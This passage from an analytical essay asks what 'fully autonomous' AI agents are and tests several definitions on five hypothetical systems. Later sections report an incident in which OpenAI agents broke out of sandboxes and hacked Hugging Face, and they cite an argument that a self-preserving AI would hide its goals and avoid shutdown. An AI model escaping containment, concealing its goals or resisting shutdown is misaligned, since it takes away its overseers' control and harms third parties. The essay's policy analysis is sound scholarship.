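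Totschnig would probably answer that the agent has no say over that highest goal. But on some accounts he discusses, a fully autonomous AI would acquire values that it also could not change later. Dennis sees no good reason why a fixed value should be compatible with full autonomy if a fixed utility function is not. The remaining difference is that the AI would have found its values itself, whereas a developer would have supplied the utility function.

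Her view makes the goal criterion harder to apply. Maximizing paper clips seems too narrow an aim for full autonomy and serving humanity seems broad enough, but a legislator would have no obvious place to draw the line between them.

### Agents built on language models

Today's language-model agents differ a lot from the factory agent. Their goals depend on both their instructions and the tendencies they acquired in training. Developers may use scores during training, but the finished model doesn't normally choose actions by looking up a utility for each possible outcome.

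Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and worked out when it holds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the result as three conditions: the agent must judge future scenarios by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how modifying itself would affect its later behaviour, and the utility function must not endorse the modification. Some simpler learning systems fail the first condition because they learn which actions bring reward without modelling what those actions lead to.

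A household assistant built on a language model could fail all three. It might write out a comparison between keeping its goal and changing it, and reach the same conclusion as the factory agent, but it is not guaranteed to make the comparison or act on it. It might also fail to foresee the effects of a change. Suppose it keeps its instructions in a file and shortens the file when it gets too long. "Keep the living room at 21°C, or 23°C when Grandma visits" becomes "keep the living room at 21°C", and the room is then too cold for Grandma, although the assistant never considered changing its goal. And if its developers had trained it to accept their corrections, its own values would favour any change they proposed.

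The finality argument therefore gives little reason to think these agents' goals are fixed. That doesn't mean the agents are likely to choose new ones, because the shortened file is a mistake and retraining is a change the company makes.

Omohundro expects such untidiness to be temporary. He argues that self-improving systems would remove inconsistencies in their preferences because these waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could spend time and energy travelling in circles for ever. He also argues that these systems would write down their goals as explicit utility functions, which would make the finality argument fit later agents better than present ones. Bostrom is less sure that agents will face pressure to be consistent, at least in their beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone trying to exploit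 its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping some of them.

Even if Omohundro is right, an agent would first have to turn a loose mixture of instructions and tendencies into one exact utility function. Several functions might fit the mixture equally well, and picking one would come close to choosing a final goal. The finality argument couldn't settle that choice, because it applies only to an agent that already has a definite goal.

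### The reply from Adewumi and colleagues

Adewumi and colleagues discuss six counterarguments to their call, one of which is that full autonomy is unattainable. As they describe it, an AI cannot rationally change its goal, so there is no cause for concern. They reject this view, relying mostly on Totschnig, and argue in particular that the ability to reconsider one's goal is a hallmark of intelligence.

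This is one of the weaker points they could have taken from his article. Totschnig himself calls the appeal to a hallmark of intelligence inconclusive, because his opponents can plausibly answer that a machine may think very differently from a person, and that what looks like obstinacy in a person may be consistency in a machine. His point about meaning, or Dennis's about imperfect models, would have been stronger.

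The tests of leading models that Adewumi and colleagues also cite show resistance to human control, not a deliberate change of final goal.

The call not to build fully autonomous agents doesn't depend on refuting the finality argument, because an agent that never changes its final goal can still be dangerous. Bostrom's paper-clip machine is dangerous because it keeps pursuing its goal long after everyone has enough paper clips. It never sets itself a new final goal, so it isn't fully autonomous in the strongest sense of the goal criterion, and a ban based only on that sense would allow it.

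## Whether a goal first set by humans rules out full autonomy

Even an agent that replaced its final goal would have started with one that people gave it. This suggests a simpler objection to full autonomy than the finality argument, because it assumes nothing about how a rational agent would choose:

1. A fully autonomous agent originates all its goals.
2. Every agent that people build gets its first goal from people.
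3. Therefore, no agent that people build is fully autonomous.

If both premises are true, a fully autonomous AI agent is impossible by definition, and a call not to build one doesn't prohibit anything that could be built.

The second premise is hard to deny. The household assistant heats the living room to 21°C because the family asked for that. Even if it stops heating the room to record birds, its interest in birds will have come from a model that a company trained. A developer could avoid the premise by letting a random process set the first goal, so that no person chose it. But an assistant with a randomly chosen goal would be no more autonomous than one that got its goal from the family.

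It can't matter very much that *humans* set the first goal, because any agent that begins to exist has to start with some goal or preference it didn't choose. Without one, it would have no basis for choosing anything.

### The comparison with people

If autonomy requires an agent to originate all its goals, no human has ever been autonomous. Babies want milk and warmth because of their genes, and children pick up much of what they later care about from parents, teachers and friends. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) grants that no person is self-made and that various influences over a lifetime explain anyone's values.

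Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, makes a similar argument about free will. Suppose a person could act freely today only if they had earlier controlled what character they would have today. They would have had to exercise that control freely, which would require still earlier control, and so on. No one could meet this requirement, because every life has a beginning. Cyr concludes that if people act freely at all, their first free actions come from a character they had no control over. They can then keep some parts of that character and change others, and so gradually become freer.

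Cyr's main illustration is a short story by Greg Egan. Its narrator, Mark, loses the ability to feel pleasure after treatment for a brain tumour. Years later a doctor gives him an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, with software that lets him adjust his own tastes. He decides to crave fruit instead of junk food. He also decides to fall in love with a particular woman, then worries that the 4,000 men really made that choice. He concludes that everyone has to build a life out of what they inherit, and that he has only had to face the details more starkly. A language model's inheritance is even more mixed, because it learns from the writing of millions of people.

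Wheeler also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that controlling something, including oneself, doesn't require controlling every cause that acts on it. A footballer taking a free kick can't control the wind, but can allow for it or even use it to score.

The wind analogy doesn't quite answer the objection, though. The wind affects where the ball goes but doesn't make the footballer want to score, whereas a first goal determines what the agent is trying to do.

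Someone could also accept that no human is fully autonomous and still keep the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of a responsible person who can speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves. Most adults have to count as autonomous in the basic sense, or the idea loses its connection with matters such as legal responsibility. If "full autonomy" meant the ideal, the argument would be sound, but it would not reassure anyone who worries about AI agents, because people who fall short of the ideal can still form terrible plans that their parents never imagined.

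### Values that somebody else implants

A better version of the objection is that some ways of acquiring a value, including AI training, prevent the value from being one's own. This version doesn't require an agent to originate everything.

A story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which Cyr retells, makes it tempting to think that a goal first set by humans rules out full autonomy. Beth is an exceptionally kind woman who worked for years to become so. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys cruelty. Her memory is intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. But she thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Many people feel that Beth didn't act freely, even though she did what she wanted and approved of wanting it.

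Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes a purer case in which two people have exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other. If only the first is autonomous, as Weimer thinks, their histories must explain why, since nothing else about them differs.

*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes Christman's test for whether a desire has an acceptable history. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. For example, a woman whose parents were musicians might look back on how they encouraged her to play the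 piano and not object. Her love of the piano is then her own, although she would never have had it without them. If she found out that they had hypnotized her every night, she might well object.

In his later account, as Weimer reports it, Mele considers in particular whether a value bypassed the person's capacities for control over their mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise their principles, and whether, as a result, they are practically unable to get rid of it. Beth's new values clearly bypassed her capacities. If she is also practically unable to get rid of them as a result, Mele would say that she doesn't possess them autonomously.

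The household assistant could acquire a value in a similar way. Suppose it has spent two years learning what makes the family comfortable, and can examine and revise its own habits. One night the company installs an update that makes it care only about saving money. If the old values were in any sense the assistant's own, the update bypassed whatever capacity it had for judging the change, much as the psychologists bypassed Beth's.

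Before the original training set its first goal, the assistant had no values and no capacities for the training to bypass. Read literally, Mele's condition therefore applies more clearly to a later update than to the first goal, which the objection is about.

A defender could reply that designing an agent's values from scratch is even more controlling than altering them later. Training does differ from upbringing, since parents influence a child slowly and imprecisely, and the child becomes better at resisting. Evolution has no intentions. A company, by contrast, can decide what it wants an assistant to value, test whether it has succeeded, and retrain the assistant if it hasn't.

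The last of these differences seems the most important. An assistant isn't really governing itself if the company can still rewrite its values, wherever those values came from. But this depends on the company's control, and would no longer hold if the company lost it. It gives no reason to think that an agent whose first goal came from humans can never be autonomous.

Under historical theories, autonomy also depends on more than a goal's origin. In another of Mele's cases, which Weimer discusses, an addiction specialist called Alice deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but can't get rid of the desire. Although she gave herself the desire after careful thought, she isn't autonomous with respect to keeping it. An agent that chose its own goal and could never drop it might be in a similar position. An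 agent that could examine the goal it was given, and abandon it for good reason, would have much of what these theories require.

So the objection also needs the premise that training bypasses an agent's reflection in a way that upbringing doesn't. This could be true of most training today, partly because it isn't clear how much reflection there is to bypass. But it would be a fact about how companies build agents, and they could build them differently, so it wouldn't make the idea of a fully autonomous agent incoherent.

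### Present structure instead of history

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the history of a person's desires doesn't matter to whether their will is free. His account of free will, which has had a large influence on theories of autonomy, depends on the difference between wanting to do something and wanting to act on a particular desire. Someone may want both to exercise and to relax, and also want to act on the desire to exercise. Roughly, their will is free if they can act on the desire they prefer.

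By this standard, Beth acts freely when she kills George. Frankfurt accepted such results. In a passage Cyr quotes, Frankfurt writes that a manipulator may give a person a whole new character, and that the person is then morally responsible for what they do because of it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether these are natural forces or another person's designs.

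Cyr agrees that Beth can be free, but thinks the psychologists have made her less free than she was, because she has less control over what she is like. This compromise is appealing because it allows for the feeling that something has gone badly wrong for Beth, without implying that people need to have created themselves to be free.

Cyr also applies the view to AI. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", a household robot called Andrew asks a court for its freedom. Andrew seems to have desires about its own desires. Cyr argues that if it does, having been programmed is no reason to think it less free than a person. On this view, a first goal set by humans would not rule out full autonomy.

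Frankfurt's approach runs into difficulty when someone has been manipulated or oppressed because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, their judgements about their own desires may be just as tainted as the desires. This is especially awkward for machines, since a company could train an assistant both to be thrifty and to be glad that it is thrifty. The company would then have produced both the desire and the approval of it. Christman's test has a similar weakness, since an agent trained to approve of its training would hardly resist it.

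It would be rash to call an assistant fully autonomous just because it approves of itself. But this is only a reason to doubt that a particular agent qualifies, and the same doubt applies to people, since many parents raise their children to be grateful for their upbringing. Neither Frankfurt's theory nor the historical theories support the premise that an autonomous agent must originate *all* its goals.

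### Autonomy at a particular task

A second version of the objection is that nothing could be "fully" autonomous, because autonomy is always relative to a task and a setting.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) says that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wanted the armed forces to use autonomy more. It thought some military leaders were holding back because they imagined computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action. It assured them that humans supervise all autonomous systems at some level. It also argued that a program's capabilities are limited by its information, computing time and algorithms, and inferred that the program's designers determine how independent it is.

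A goal first set by humans doesn't by itself rule out full autonomy. The programmers of a chess engine choose its algorithms and how long it may think, yet it can beat them with moves they didn't foresee. Limits on an agent restrict what it can do without determining what it will do within them. The statement about supervision described military systems in 2012, and it doesn't follow that an unsupervised system is impossible. Continued human supervision of every system is much of what Mitchell and colleagues are asking for.

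The comparison with soldiers also does little to support the objection. Soldiers aren't fully autonomous in the board's sense, but they can still mutiny, which is why armies have laws against it.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) develop the board's point in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They write that autonomy can mean self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). An ordinary thermostat has a good deal of both when it only has to regulate the temperature of a house, but it wouldn't work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Even a member of the US Navy's special forces, whom most people would consider highly autonomous, depends on a team, and the team depends on the rest of the mission. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that nobody and nothing can perform competently at every task in every situation, and conclude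 that full autonomy, in the simplistic sense people usually have in mind, is "barely possible".

This is a serious problem for definitions that require an agent to be able to do everything, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 level, at which an agent can perform all tasks without oversight or control. But competence at everything is a matter of self-sufficiency, and the calls are mostly about self-directedness. An agent can be free of outside control and still be bad at its job, like the trip-booking agent that fills a hotel in Lisbon, Ohio, while everyone sleeps. Bradshaw and colleagues warn about this combination, which they call over-trust. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which NASA let early Mars rovers do less by themselves than they could have because a failure would have been so expensive.

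A term can be relative and still have a meaning. A hotel can be fully booked on the night of 4 May, even though no hotel is fully booked for every night. Similarly, an agent could be fully autonomous at making payments from a certain account if nobody could stop it from making them.

Anyone who calls for such agents not to be built has to specify which tasks and settings they mean. A trip-booking agent might search for flights by itself, ask before it pays, and have no access to the traveller's work email. The Defense Science Board noticed that a system can be at several levels of autonomy at once in this way, and partly for that reason recommended that the military stop using levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls the technical notion of autonomy used in robotics "relative and gradual". A rule that names the task and the degree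 of human control can use that notion even if philosophers have not agreed on their own.

### Responsibility for assigned goals

A third version of the objection is about who is to blame. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke out and hacked Hugging Face while carrying out tasks they had been given. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) argues that this shows how little agency even the most sophisticated AI agents have. He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and he tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests.

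At least 30% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, yet the agents kept trying to succeed at them. Fernández-Macías thinks that real agents would have questioned such absurd tasks and probably refused them, and that if they had broken out, they would have done it to be free. He recognizes that people also obey absurd orders, but says that they have to overcome their own judgement, values or discomfort to do so, while these systems have nothing to overcome. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who define the goals and the conditions under which the agents work.

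Persistence at a hopeless task isn't very good evidence that the goal came from someone else. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, but amateurs kept trying for pleasure. An agent with its own goals also need not want freedom above all, and might want to solve puzzles instead.

A few of the OpenAI agents refused to take part and called the others' actions unethical. Fernández-Macías attributes this to statistical variation, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in during others. He has a point, since consistent refusal would be better evidence of a stable value. But people are inconsistent too, and someone may refuse a dubious request one day and agree to it another.

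His test has a deeper problem with refusals that come from training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. If those refusals count, some of these agents may have passed. If they don't, the reason must be that values from training can't be an agent's own, which is the claim the test was supposed to help settle. He is more convincing about the agents that ended their own runs to help the rest. Their training had taught them to cooperate, and such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, so the agents' talk of "sacrifice" needn't mean much.

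The conclusion about responsibility is more persuasive than the argument for it, since the conclusion doesn't depend on agents lacking goals of their own. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even though employees have their own goals. Ferreira also makes an agent's owner responsible when nobody has authority to direct it, regardless of where its goals came from.

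Denying that an agent has its own goals also doesn't show which people are responsible. Wheeler describes an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. The software had trouble identifying her and didn't register the need for emergency braking until about a second before impact. Automatic emergency braking was unavailable because the engineers had feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. Nobody would say the car had set its own goal, but it was still hard to know whether to blame the company, the engineers or the driver. Some philosophers think there can be a "responsibility gap", in which neither a human nor a machine is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people don't usually assume somebody is responsible for every event, and suggests that the real issue may be who bears the risk.

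Fernández-Macías is right to resist the excuse that "the agents did it", which a company might use to avoid blame for a product it had advertised as fully autonomous. But he doesn't claim that the incident was less worrying because the agents were serving assigned goals, and that fact would have given the hacked company little reassurance. People can also know whom to blame after an incident and still want such agents not to be built.

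### Which criteria the objection affects

The original argument about the first goal doesn't affect a call based on the code criterion. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, a fully autonomous agent starts from a user's request, so they don't require it to invent its first task. They are concerned with the program it writes to carry out the request and whether anything limits that program's effects.

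Who first set the goal makes no difference under the involvement criterion either. The traveller can choose the destination and then take no part in the decisions that follow. Under the override criterion, an agent whose only goal came from a person may still be dangerous because nobody can now stop it. Under Ferreira's definition, an agent can also be autonomous when all its goals originally came from outside.

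That leaves the goal criterion, under which an agent is fully autonomous if it sets or changes its own goals. An agent can only change a goal it already has, and a person may well have supplied that goal. An agent can also set a new goal after receiving its first from someone else. Adewumi and colleagues write of a system that can develop its own objectives, which it could do years after its developers gave it an initial one.

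The argument defeats the goal criterion only if full autonomy requires an agent to originate every goal it has ever had. A ban doesn't need to target agents of that kind, but its wording could accidentally limit it to them. If a law covered only agents that "originate their own goals", the developer of the bird-watching assistant could trace its interest in birds to its training text and claim that the goal came from people. It would be safer for the law to cover agents that pursue goals nobody asked them to pursue.

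## The definitions applied to the same five systems

The differences between the definitions would matter little if they all picked out much the same systems. They don't, and the easiest way to see this is to keep the systems fixed and change only the definition. Here are five to try:

- A coding agent works in a sandbox. A developer asks it to repair the checkout page of an online shop, and for three hours it writes and runs programs without asking for approval. The sandbox keeps those programs away from the live shop, and the developer can stop the agent at any time.
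- A household assistant has fixed tools for checking the fridge, ordering from one supermarket and setting the heating. In January the family told it to keep the kitchen stocked, and it now places orders without asking. They can switch it off.
- A driverless taxi takes passengers wherever they ask to go. Staff in a control room can halt it, and they help when it meets something it can't handle.
- A trading agent has fixed tools for checking prices and for buying and selling cryptocurrency. Somebody launched it and told it to make a profit. It runs on a network with no central operator, nobody has the key to its wallet any more, and nobody can now halt it.
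- A general AI can do almost any intellectual task. A company built it to design medicines, but it has replaced that final goal and now cares only about classifying beetles. The company can still switch it off.

Coding agents, household assistants and driverless taxis exist. The trading agent would be an unstoppable agent as Allen and colleagues define the term, and the general AI is imaginary.

In the table, "yes" means that the system is fully autonomous by that criterion.

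| System | Code: creates and runs new code | Code: does so beyond predefined constraints | Involvement | Override | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Yes | No, if the sandbox holds | Yes | No | No |
| Household assistant | No | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Driverless taxi | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Trading agent | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| General AI | Probably | Depends on its limits | Probably | No | Yes |

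No two rows are the same, and no system gets a "yes" all the way across.

### The disputed verdicts

The coding agent falls outside the stricter wording only as long as its sandbox works. PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of theirs, so a "no" in this column is partly a prediction that the sandbox will work.

Its "yes" for involvement is also open to argument. Nobody takes part in the hundreds of small decisions about how to repair the page during the three hours of work, but the developer will probably read the finished code before putting it into the live shop. The decision to put it there is the only one that affects customers, so someone who cares mainly about them could reasonably say that a person is involved.

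Whether the household assistant sets its own goals depends on what counts as a goal. Its entry in the table would be "yes" if every task an agent starts by itself counted, and "no" if only a new final goal did. On the first reading, a pump that empties a cellar whenever the water rises would also set its own goals, which is a good reason to prefer the second.

The taxi's passenger chooses the destination and then usually does nothing. The control-room staff are harder to classify, because on a ride where the car sends them no request for help, no person takes part in the driving. Classifying the taxi by how the company designed it would count the staff as involved on every ride, while classifying it by what happens might make it fully autonomous on some rides but not others.

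The taxi clearly does not meet the code criterion, since it drives with software that its developers wrote or trained. But Mitchell and colleagues also use "fully autonomous" in the ordinary motoring sense, when they describe vehicles ranging from consumer cars with some autonomy to "fully autonomous systems tested in controlled environments". The phrase has a different meaning in their table of levels.

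The trading agent's "yes" for override depends on what "no human is able" means. If thousands of people run the computers on its network, and most of them must agree before they can block its trades, they can stop it together but no one can do so alone. The "yes" in the table is based on the assumption that they won't agree. If they did, the verdict would change even though the agent stayed the same.

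The general AI's row has many hedges because its description leaves out so much. It could surely write programs, but the company may not let it run them. If it can run them, whether it meets the stricter wording depends on what those programs can reach, which an off switch doesn't limit. It decided alone to switch from medicines to beetles, although someone may approve each of its experiments.

Its "no" for override is the least certain verdict in the table. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would have to avoid being turned off, and that while it was weaker than people, it would rationally hide its goals and act as if it shared theirs. An AI that loved beetles might keep designing medicines until the company could no longer turn it off. The company may therefore have a switch that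 works today but not know that it needs to use it.

### Joining criteria with "or" and "and"

If meeting any one criterion is enough, the definition covers four of the five systems, and also the fifth, the taxi, if its control-room staff don't count as taking part. It covers none of them if a system has to meet every criterion, though the general AI comes closest and is excluded only because it has an off switch. Both counts are the same under either wording of the code criterion.

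Each of the four criteria describes a missing safeguard: a limit on what the agent's code can reach, a person who takes part in its decisions, somebody who can stop it, or a goal that came from people. Developers must provide all four safeguards if a ban joins the criteria with "or", but they need only one, of their choice, if it joins them with "and".

The "or" ban would require the taxi company to involve a person in the driving and the family to approve every bag of rice. Under the "and" ban, a company could release an agent that wrote unrestricted code, chose its own goals and worked alone, as long as somebody could switch it off. The company could also leave out the off switch if the agent asked a person to approve its plan every morning. Developers would choose the cheapest safeguard, and a daily approval message costs almost nothing.

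Combining several imperfect criteria doesn't average out their faults. A definition that joins them with "or" includes every harmless system that meets any one of them, and a definition that joins them with "and" excludes every dangerous system that fails any one of them.

"Or" covers most of its systems because of the involvement criterion. Without that criterion, and with the stricter wording about code, it definitely covers only the trading agent and the general AI. The table's wording about code would add the coding agent, and a broad reading of "goal" would add the household assistant. The trading agent and the general AI are probably the two systems most people would least want built, so this combination looks promising, but five invented examples can't establish that a rule is good. The combination would also keep the practical problems of its parts, since it is hard to prove in advance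 that nobody can stop an agent, and a developer can often describe a new goal as an interpretation of the old one.

Another compromise would be to require any two of the four criteria. With the stricter wording about code, this would cover the trading agent, and also the general AI if nobody takes part in its decisions. But it would not cover a trading agent that nobody could stop if the agent asked its owner to choose between two trades, because counting criteria gives a missing approval prompt the same weight as a missing off switch.

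The published definitions mostly avoid the extremes, but they leave gaps. Adewumi and colleagues' definition requires both the ability to develop objectives and the absence of responsible oversight. It covers the general AI only if its oversight is inadequate, which it might well be if the company has a switch but nobody watching. The trading agent has no oversight, but the definition doesn't cover it because a person told it to make a profit.

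The coding agent is fully autonomous under the table of levels in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, but the trading agent is not. Neither is fully autonomous under the paper's wording about constraints. Yet the trading agent is the closest of the five systems to a condition the paper mentions, in which people cede all human control.

### Whether fully autonomous agents already exist

In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey published in September 2026, Lassiter and Bent of Duke University write that fully autonomous AI agents "are not yet in operation". At that time, coding agents that create and run new code were in everyday use. Willison had already remarked, when Google released its agent, that all three of the largest AI labs offered one that could read and write files and run commands. Such agents fit the highest level in Mitchell and colleagues' table.

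The survey discusses agents that write software and the benchmarks that test them. But it defines autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, and does not mention writing code as a sign of autonomy. Someone could therefore agree with Lassiter and Bent on every fact about a coding agent and still disagree with them about whether fully autonomous agents exist.

The answers would differ even among the scales that Lassiter and Bent reproduce. At the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, an agent can perform all tasks without oversight or control. None of the five systems clearly reaches that level. The trading agent has no oversight but can do only one job, and the general AI can do nearly every job but has an off switch. By that standard, the survey's claim is probably right.

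The scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang leads to the opposite conclusion, because its top level allows an off switch and already has examples. The coding agent would reach that level if the developer could only watch and stop the work, but not if the developer could also send corrections partway through.

Lassiter and Bent also include a four-level scale from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. At the second-highest level, a system acts by itself unless a human steps in to stop it. At the highest, it acts without any human involvement. The trading agent belongs at the highest level. The coding agent and the household assistant would be one level lower if somebody was watching them, and so would the general AI, because the company could step in. The general AI, which has switched from medicine to beetles, would then be at the same level as the household assistant, which buys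 rice.

Lassiter and Bent cite a 2025 work for their statement that none are in operation, so it may describe a somewhat earlier situation. They also say in a note to another scale that *most* AI agents are not fully autonomous, which would be an odd way to put it if none were. It would be a mistake to read much into a single sentence of a long survey mainly about how to measure agents.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives a more definite reason to think full autonomy is still some way off. Sifakis holds that fully autonomous agents need to make decisions based on values, redirect their own goals, resolve conflicts and reason about norms. He also says an agent's autonomy grows with the richness of the goals it can pursue, so the trading agent would score poorly.

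He also values reliability. For safety-critical tasks he wants systems that fail about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in roughly 11,400 years of continuous operation. That standard is sensible for a taxi, but none of the four criteria requires an agent to be good at its job, so a trading agent that loses money every day could still be impossible to stop.

Part of the disagreement about whether fully autonomous agents exist today is therefore only about words, and would disappear if people named their criterion. Such agents exist under the plain wording of the code criterion, and millions of lines of their code are in use. They also exist under the involvement criterion, and did so before any of them used a language model.

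The other two criteria leave open questions. Whether anyone is running an agent that nobody can stop is a factual question, and finding one would settle it. Whether agents have goals of their own is more controversial. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls the idea that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense". He says it is easy to produce examples of an AI developing goals nobody gave it, and that people seldom see this in popular models because developers train it out. If he is right, developers are keeping such agents off the market by choice and could reverse that choice. But an AI can develop an extra goal without replacing its final one, so his claim doesn't show that anything like the beetle-loving AI exists.

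### Boundaries based on reach and ability

Some people who want to stop the development or sale of AI agents don't use "fully autonomous" as the test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, wrote *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) in response to a run of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants companies to withdraw these agents until they can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes".

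Aguirre, a physicist, wants governments to prevent the development of what he calls full AGI. He places the danger at the "triple-intersection of high autonomy, broad generality, and superhuman intelligence". By autonomy he means independence of action, by generality the range of tasks a system can handle, and by intelligence its competence at cognitive tasks.

Bengio and colleagues use "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for AI that is superior to humans in intelligence. They think people should either "choose to not build ASI agents" or wait until somebody has worked out a safe design. They draw the boundary using three components of agency. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none, because they can't act on the world. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning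 to losing. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Each comes in degrees, and they argue that agency is dangerous only when all three are present.

| System | Marcus: open-ended, with internet access | Aguirre: autonomous, general and superhuman | Bengio and colleagues: a superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | If the sandbox lets it online | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
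| Household assistant | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Driverless taxi | No | No | No |
| Trading agent | Probably not | No | No |
| General AI | If it is online | Yes, if it at least matches top experts | Yes, if it surpasses people |

None of these boundaries rules out the taxi, and probably none rules out the household assistant, which is an advantage over the involvement criterion. Marcus's title could be stretched to cover the assistant, because it uses the internet to order from the supermarket. He doesn't define "open-ended", but an assistant with three household tools doesn't seem to qualify. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, from November 2026, Marcus says the issue is whether people can control the models and whether the models are "empowered to roam the internet". The assistant can reach only one shop, so it doesn't roam the internet.

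The coding agent is open-ended because it can write almost any program, so whether the recall covers it depends on whether it has internet access. In August, Marcus told William Brangham in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) that a sandbox is supposed to keep a system from reaching the internet. The recall would not cover an agent in such a sandbox. But many programming tasks involve downloading other people's code, and if a developer opened the sandbox to allow this, the recall might cover the agent again.

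Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI restricted to the internet could still do a great deal, since the leader of an organization could now do all of their work remotely. Cutting off the internet would greatly reduce an agent's affordances, but they warn that even an AI confined to a sandbox can affect the world through the people who talk to it.

Under Aguirre's definition, the coding agent's status depends on the model inside it. He lists advanced coding assistants as examples of "Tool AI", the powerful but controllable systems he wants people to build instead. In March 2025 he wrote that general AI systems still needed constant human oversight, but an agent that works for three hours without approval no longer fits that description. If it also uses a general-purpose model, it may lack only one of his three properties, superhuman intelligence. The developer could then move it across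 Aguirre's boundary by installing a better model, without changing the sandbox or the off switch.

The result also depends on the thresholds for "high" and "broad". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy and generality from 0 to 5. They give Waymo's car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while AlphaGo gets 3 and 1, ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3 and 3. If "high" and "broad" mean at least 4, none of the four systems has both. If they mean at least 3, Claude has both and is outside the boundary only because of its intelligence. Aguirre defines full AGI more exactly, as AI that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, but systems just below that level must still be judged by degree.

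To help enforce the boundary, he proposes that governments put hard caps on the computation developers use to train and run AI, and hold the developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm. Because a cap is a number, inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether an agent was "autonomous". But a cap wouldn't account for most of what distinguishes the five systems, such as approval prompts and off switches.

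The trading agent is the awkward case for all three boundaries. It is on the internet and nobody can control it, so it fits the concern that Marcus described in November, but it has a single job, so "open-ended" describes it poorly. Aguirre's boundary excludes it because it isn't general. Bengio and colleagues expect loss of control to come from an AI intelligent enough to free itself, but the trading agent is beyond control because somebody put it where nobody could reach it.

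Aguirre, like Bengio and colleagues, fears catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. A stubborn trading program is unlikely to cause one, so leaving it out isn't a fault by their own standards. They require a system to meet every condition and accept that this leaves out lesser dangers. A group that wanted to prevent every serious harm by an agent would need a different definition. Someone who lost their savings to the trading program would reasonably want a rule that covers it, and Aguirre does propose lighter regulation for systems that lack one of the three properties.

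Neither Aguirre nor Bengio and colleagues make an exception for the general AI's off switch. Aguirre thinks superhuman general AI would be inherently uncontrollable, so he would give little weight to the company's confidence in the switch. The beetles don't affect the verdict either, since the AI would be just as far over the boundary if it still wanted to design medicines, as the company intended.

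The two boundaries may require different levels of capability. An AI that only matched the best human experts in every field would count as full AGI for Aguirre. Bengio and colleagues distinguish intelligence comparable to humans from intelligence superior to them, and apply their condition about not building to the superior kind. But they might well consider such an AI superior, since no single person is a top expert in everything.

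The three calls also ask for different things. Marcus wants a recall, which applies to products on the market. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a recall alone would not have removed them, although it might have pressed the company to be more careful. In the interview with Brangham, Marcus also asked for monitoring of agents, working sandboxes, and criminal liability for companies that neglect such practices and cause harm, all of which could apply to a test. A recall would do nothing about the trading agent, because nobody, including its seller, can halt it. Aguirre wants to stop development itself, while Bengio and colleagues would permit it once somebody has found a safe design.

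### What to find out about a call and a system

Suppose that a company advertises a "fully autonomous AI analyst" that works while its customers sleep. The advertisement reveals only that nobody has to take part in the analyst's decisions, which settles the involvement criterion and very little else. Someone who wants to know whether a particular call covers it needs these facts:

- What the call asks people not to do. Building the analyst, selling it and running it without a sandbox are different acts, and often different people do them.
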